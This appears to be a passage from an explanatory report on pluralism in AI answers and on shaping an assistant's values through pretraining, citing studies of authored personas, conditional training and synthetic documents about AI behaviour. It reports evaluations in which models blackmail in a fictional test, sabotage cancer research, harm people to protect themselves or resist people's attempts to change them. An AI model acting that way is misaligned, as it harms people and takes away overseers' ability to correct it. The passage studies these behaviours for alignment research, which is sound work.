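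Chooi and colleagues propose the *proportional veto core*, in which each group's power to block statements is proportional to its size. A coalition with 30 per cent of the voters can block a statement if all its members prefer more than 70 per cent of the alternatives to it. In the example, any coalition larger than 1 per cent could block the insult, because its members prefer 99 per cent of the alternatives. The guarantee depends on how the alternatives are generated, since a biased model could fill the list with statements that the minority dislikes equally. Theguarantee also excludes only what a group likes least, and doesn't ensure that the group's own view appears.

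The designers accept that the voting rule can be changed, and Tessler, Evans and colleagues say a different rule could deliberately amplify minorities. The choice of rule may matter less when every candidate statement is already a compromise. DeepMind tried three rules in a 2022 predecessor, including one that considered only the most dissenting person, and The Decoder's *Deepmind's new language model makes compromises* reports no significant difference between them.

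Some critics reject consensus as a goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises an argument by Volpe that optimising for consensus may conflict with deliberation, and that Habermas did not think discussion should aim at consensus. Like blending, a statement everyone can accept may leave out the positions people actually hold, which is a drawback for someone who wants to understand a disagreement.

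### Which rule suits which use

A model that forecasts a poll should weight viewpoints by their population shares and check those shares for each group. Any other weighting would be an error. For example, taking the square root of each share in the town's 60/30/10 split and rescaling would give 47/33/19, a distance of 0.13 from the residents' real opinions. Corpus share is right for a historian or sociologist who wants to know what people wrote online, as long as the conclusions are about the text.

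When a person asks for advice, sampling by any of these weights gives them one view by chance. It is better for the model to set out the main options and ask what matters to them, because their own circumstances are more relevant than a national percentage. If bad advice could seriously harm a small group, the developer should also check the answers against that group's needs, as under the worst-served rule.

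When an answer is meant to inform a debate, a viewpoint's weight is the space it gets. Dividing 500 words by population share gives legalisation 300 words, medical use 150 and a ban 50, which is barely enough to explain why people support a ban. Dividing them by corpus share would give the ban 5 words. Roughly equal space works better if the answer also states how many people support each position, excludes claims that the evidence has settled, and merges positions that differ only in wording. Wu and Bodhwani likewise accept that a tool for deliberation may give neglected arguments more prominence than their popularity would give them, as long as its developers disclose this.

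A group that must act together eventually needs one decision, and a vote is then more appropriate than a mixture of answers. Conitzer and colleagues point out that groups can sometimes avoid a joint decision by building separate AI systems, just as diners who disagree can go to different restaurants. A national government that wants one system for all its citizens doesn't have that option.

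## Writing a chosen persona into the pretraining data

A developer can also change what an assistant says while leaving the existing training text almost unchanged. The developer adds a speaker with values the developer has written down, then trains the assistant to answer as that speaker. This addresses undesirable views more than missing ones. In the vaccine example, a model would still learn how believers in the tracking chips write, but its assistant could answer as a different speaker.

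Under Anthropic's persona selection model, the assistant inherits its values from characters learned in pretraining. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) wrote a new character into the pretraining text so that post-training could select a suitable one.

### How Synthetic Persona Pretraining works

The method starts from a constitution, a written statement of the values the assistant should have. The constitution has 35 articles in six areas, including dignity, safety, honesty and the use of power. The researchers selected about 10 per cent of the documents in a corpus of 500 billion tokens. They took every document that a classifier rated harmful and a random sample of harmless ones with the same total number of tokens. A language model read each selected document up to a random point and wrote a first-person reflection, which the researchers inserted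 there. The reflections average 53 tokens and cite the articles that apply. After a passage that insults an ethnic group, for example, the model might write an objection that cites the article on hate speech.

A special token before each reflection marks the change of speaker. No other speaker follows this token in the pretraining text, so the token raises the new persona's weight in the mixture formula to nearly 1. The persona can therefore have a strong effect even though its reflections make up only 0.55 per cent of the training tokens.

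The other voices stay in the corpus because the model still trains on the original documents. The model cannot use a reflection to predict the text that follows. A racist essay continues as its author wrote it, and the model learns to predict both the essay and the assistant's objection.

Post-training then has to attach the assistant to this persona, a step that Minder and colleagues call persona binding. They fine-tuned each model on 300,000 conversations in which the assistant's answers expressed the constitution's values in the same first-person voice. Nine in ten conversations began with ordinary requests, and the rest began with safety-related ones.

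Writing the reflections took about 13,000 hours of processor time, roughly twice as much as pretraining the study's larger model size. That time depends on the number of documents, so it would be a smaller share of the total for a larger model.

### Early and late reflections

Minder and colleagues trained five versions of each model and gave all five the same post-training:

- **Vanilla** had ordinary pretraining.
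- **Filtered** did not learn from the documents rated harmful.
- **Early** had reflections throughout pretraining.
- **Late** had the same reflections, but only in the final stage of pretraining.
- **Early and late** had the reflections twice.

The smaller models had 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. The larger ones had 3 billion and trained on 500 billion.

One test described 678 situations and offered four plausible actions for each, only one of which followed the constitution. The larger early model chose correctly 66.7 per cent of the time and the vanilla model 55.2 per cent, while guessing would score 25 per cent. Two much stronger models scored above 90 per cent on a sample of the questions without seeing the constitution, so most of the correct answers follow from values that other developers' models already express.

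A second test used moral dilemmas that the training had not targeted. In one, an AI discovers fabricated results in the trial of a life-saving drug and must report them or hide them to keep the drug available. The larger early model chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the vanilla model. Late reflections brought almost no improvement. The advantage of early over late reflections grew from about 4 points in the smaller models to 19 in the larger ones.

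The trend is promising, but it has only two points, and the larger models differed in both size and amount of training text. The reported margins of error also leave out chance differences between training runs. Introducing reflections late worked at least as well as starting early against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into helping with harmful requests.

The vanilla model did best on one kind of dilemma, in which the risky choice was to resist people's attempts to change the AI. This may be because firmly held values make an assistant harder to correct, which would make a mistake in the constitution more serious. Minder and colleagues did not test that explanation.

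### When post-training does not match the persona

The persona has little effect on how the model responds to the dilemmas if post-training uses a different voice. Minder and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with the same requests but used the source datasets' original answers. The early model's advantage on risky choices appeared only when the answers matched the persona. Adding the special token from pretraining to the conversations made little difference.

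The mixture account predicts this, because answers in another voice are evidence that someone else is speaking. Before any post-training, the larger early model chose risky options only 2.8 points less often than the vanilla model, but the gap was 18.2 points after matched post-training.

Binding can also bring out values never mentioned in post-training. The researchers removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article, then asked questions to which that article applied. Averaged over five articles, the early model cited the missing article 21 per cent as often as it did after full fine-tuning, while the vanilla model never cited it.

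An assistant's values may depend on which character it is playing. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4 on a story in which an AI could sabotage cancer research. The model misbehaved much more often when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. A user who asks an assistant to speak as someone else may therefore lose some of the authored persona's protection.

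### Filtering, tagging and adding text

Filtering out undesirable text can also remove minority groups' writing. In Minder and colleagues' study, for example, a stronger model re-examined 975 documents that the classifier had given the worst possible rating. It confirmed 2.7 per cent of the ratings and judged 61 per cent of the documents harmless, including safety data sheets and computer code. A filter would discard these documents, whereas Synthetic Persona Pretraining keeps them and adds an unnecessary comment. Filtering also did not produce the early model's improvement on the dilemmas.

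Tagging keeps the text but labels it. *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023) describes a method called conditional training, in which a reward model scores the text and the language model learns to predict it given the score. A developer can then ask the model for high-scoring text. Conditional training reduced undesirable content by up to a factor of ten and satisfied preferences much better than ordinary pretraining followed by fine-tuning on feedback. *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) reports that it did best overall among five methods, though filtering led to better results on a programming test. Later work got good results on toxicity by tagging only part of the corpus.

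A tag for approved text still covers everyone who wrote such text, so tagging preserves more variety among acceptable speakers than a single authored persona does. But it depends on the reward model's scores to determine what is acceptable, and it doesn't show the language model how an assistant should respond to text tagged as unacceptable.

A third option is to add documents about the behaviour a developer wants. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens. For one version they removed text about AI systems. For two others they kept that text and added synthetic news articles, stories and research papers, which made up about 1 per cent of the data. AI systems behaved badly in the documents added for one version and well in those added for the other. The table shows how often each base model chose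 the worse of two actions when told it was an AI assistant.

| Pretraining text | Questions with matching synthetic documents | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

The second column is the better test because thousands of synthetic documents described situations like each question in the first. In both columns, adding good examples worked better than removing text about AI. The added documents often show an AI considering a harmful action and rejecting it, which a model trained on filtered text would rarely see. After post-training, even the model trained on examples of badly behaved AI did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure may make bad behaviour easier for post-training to target. If so, a developer need not remove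 every undesirable view from the training data to keep an assistant from adopting such views.

The two studies had different results on timing. Tice and colleagues found that adding documents in only the last 1 per cent of training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. After post-training, the models given documents late chose the worse action 15.2 per cent of the time, compared with 13.2 per cent for those given them throughout. Model size cannot explain the difference between the studies, because these models were larger than those that benefited from early reflections. A more likely reason is that the added documents described the kind of situation in the test, while the reflections had to carry over to unfamiliar dilemmas.

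These experiments mostly measure whether an assistant would deceive people, seek power or help with something harmful. Neither study tested whether the assistant's opinions on disputed policies became more or less varied.

### Whether later training overrides the persona

Although post-training puts strong pressure on a model, a small change to the pretraining text can still matter when the post-training examples don't distinguish between two personas. Suppose personas A and B start out equally likely, and extra documents make A four times as likely as B. If both would give the same answers to every post-training example, A's probability stays at 80 per cent instead of 50, and the pretraining text affects what the assistant does in situations that post-training never covered. If post-training instead provides evidence that favours A by 1,000 to 1, the final odds are 4,000 to 1 instead of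 1,000 to 1, a difference that hardly anyone would notice.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Model Spec Midtraining* with a deliberately trivial example. They gave two copies of a Llama model different documents between pretraining and fine-tuning. One set attributed a list of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed the same list to pro-American values. They then fine-tuned both copies on the same conversations about cheese. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second gave more pro-American answers to political questions.

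The effects that Tice and colleagues found also persisted after fine-tuning and preference training. When told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the version trained on extra documents about well-behaved AI chose the worse action 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the ordinary version. However, enough post-training can sometimes make the extra documents unnecessary. In Li and colleagues' tests of whether an AI would harm people to protect itself, one model without the documents caught up after fine-tuning on up to 80,000 examples that included written reasoning.

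Minder and colleagues also trained their finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. Every version became worse at following the constitution and at resisting harmful requests. The early versions still followed the constitution better than the others. The success rate of plain harmful requests rose from about 2 per cent to between 20 and 60 per cent. Mixing in 3,000 of the original safety examples restored both constitution-following and resistance to harmful requests.

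Reinforcement learning is a harder test of whether a persona lasts, and Minder and colleagues did not try it. Their post-training used about 145 million tokens, compared with 500 billion in pretraining, whereas some developers now use about as much computation for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The best evidence that a persona can survive reinforcement learning comes from Kutasov and colleagues at Anthropic. Training on documents about Claude's constitution and stories about admirable AIs reduced the rate of blackmail in a fictional test from 65 to 19 per cent. In their experiments, improvements of this kind lasted through reinforcement learning. But the model without this extra training also behaved better as reinforcement learning went on, so the rewards probably did not work against the persona.

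Studies of reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers, such as solutions to math problems, give mixed evidence. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) found that directions for character traits form early in pretraining and can still steer the model after post-training. Preference training weakened these traits most, and reinforcement learning reduced them only slightly further. This shows that the traits remain available, but not that the assistant expresses them by default.

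*PerMix-RLVR* (2026), however, reports that this kind of training makes a model less faithful to a persona in its instructions, such as a kindergartener solving mathematics problems. Its comparison between model families cannot isolate the cause, since the families differ in other ways. The finding is also more worrying for steerable pluralism than for an authored assistant, because a model that ignores requests to change character could still keep its default persona.

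*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety* raises a more fundamental objection about artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI far more capable than people. It accepts that personas seem to work for current models, but argues that the training text contains no writing by a real superintelligence, so reinforcement learning would have to build abilities that no learned character has. People might not endorse the resulting values after reflection. One reader replied that the motivations strengthened during earlier training would mostly persist as the model became more capable. Another proposed using personas only for human-level AI researchers, which could then work on making ASI safe. No experiment can settle this objection yet, and it has little bearing on how present-day assistants discuss drug laws. The experiment still needed for those assistants is to put an authored persona through long reinforcement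 learning whose rewards ignore its values.

### One authored voice or several

With an authored persona, the assistant's values depend less on the corpus and the raters, and much more on a document that a few people wrote. Minder and colleagues wrote theirs with the help of AI agents and modelled it closely on Claude's constitution. Six co-authors reviewed 83 sample reflections, and the researchers used those reviews to calibrate an automated judge. The judge helped them choose and instruct the model that wrote the rest. A very small group therefore set the tone of 51 million reflections. Still, outsiders can read a constitution and object to particular articles, which they can't easily do with 500 billion tokens of web text.

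A single persona can represent diverse viewpoints if it describes disagreements fairly. The constitution favours presenting multiple perspectives, and the guidelines for contested texts call for reflections that "map the disagreement rather than take a side". A note on drug use and other conduct whose legality varies between countries allows reflections to acknowledge the dispute without prejudging it. An assistant that learned this habit from thousands of articles about marijuana might set out the positions of full legalisation, medical use only and prohibition without being asked, which would be Overton pluralism.

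But someone has to decide which questions are open, and this constitution treats some that divide the public as settled. It lists acknowledging systemic disadvantage as an example of good conduct and dismissing climate harm as a violation. People who disagree would see what the developer considers basic decency as the developer's politics. Filtering has the same problem with what the model reads, and an authored persona extends it to what the assistant says.

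The evaluation also did not reward pluralism, since each question about the constitution had one correct answer and the researchers did not measure how many viewpoints the assistant presented or how well it could still speak for other people. In their analysis of values, the larger models with early reflections ranked truthfulness and justice highest, while the others ranked learning and creativity highest. This brought the early models closer to six well-known assistants, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Minder and colleagues treat the resemblance as a good sign, but if every developer writes a similar constitution, people who ask several companies' assistants will find even fewer differences than they do now.

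Several constitutions could in principle produce several personas. The cheese experiment shows that training two separate models on different documents can give them different values despite identical fine-tuning. To keep the personas in one model, a developer could give each constitution its own special token and add reflections from each to the same documents. A user could then choose a persona, a form of steerable pluralism. If all the constitutions shared one token, the model would learn a mixture of them, weighted by how many reflections each had, and post-training would probably narrow that mixture. Even with separate tokens, each persona would need its own matching conversations for binding, and someone would still have to choose the default.

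Each additional persona would require more computation. At the rate Minder and colleagues report, reflections for ten constitutions would take about 130,000 processor hours, roughly twenty times what it took to pretrain their 3-billion-parameter model. They tested only one persona, so their experiments don't show whether several would stay distinct.

Communities could write the constitutions themselves, which would give them more control than training a model on whatever their members happened to post. However, a language model would still write the reflections and might fill gaps in the constitution with outsiders' stereotypes, so members would need to review samples and correct the instructions before the full run.

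They would probably also need to explain the positions they list. Li and colleagues compared a short set of rules with two longer versions, one that explained the values behind each rule and one that added more detailed rules. With the short set, one model misused its own rules to justify harmful actions in 20 per cent of cases. The detailed rules reduced this to 12 per cent and the explanations to 2 per cent. A constitution that only lists "keep marijuana illegal" gives a model little guidance on a new question, such as whether to expunge old convictions. People who support prohibition for different reasons may well answer it differently.
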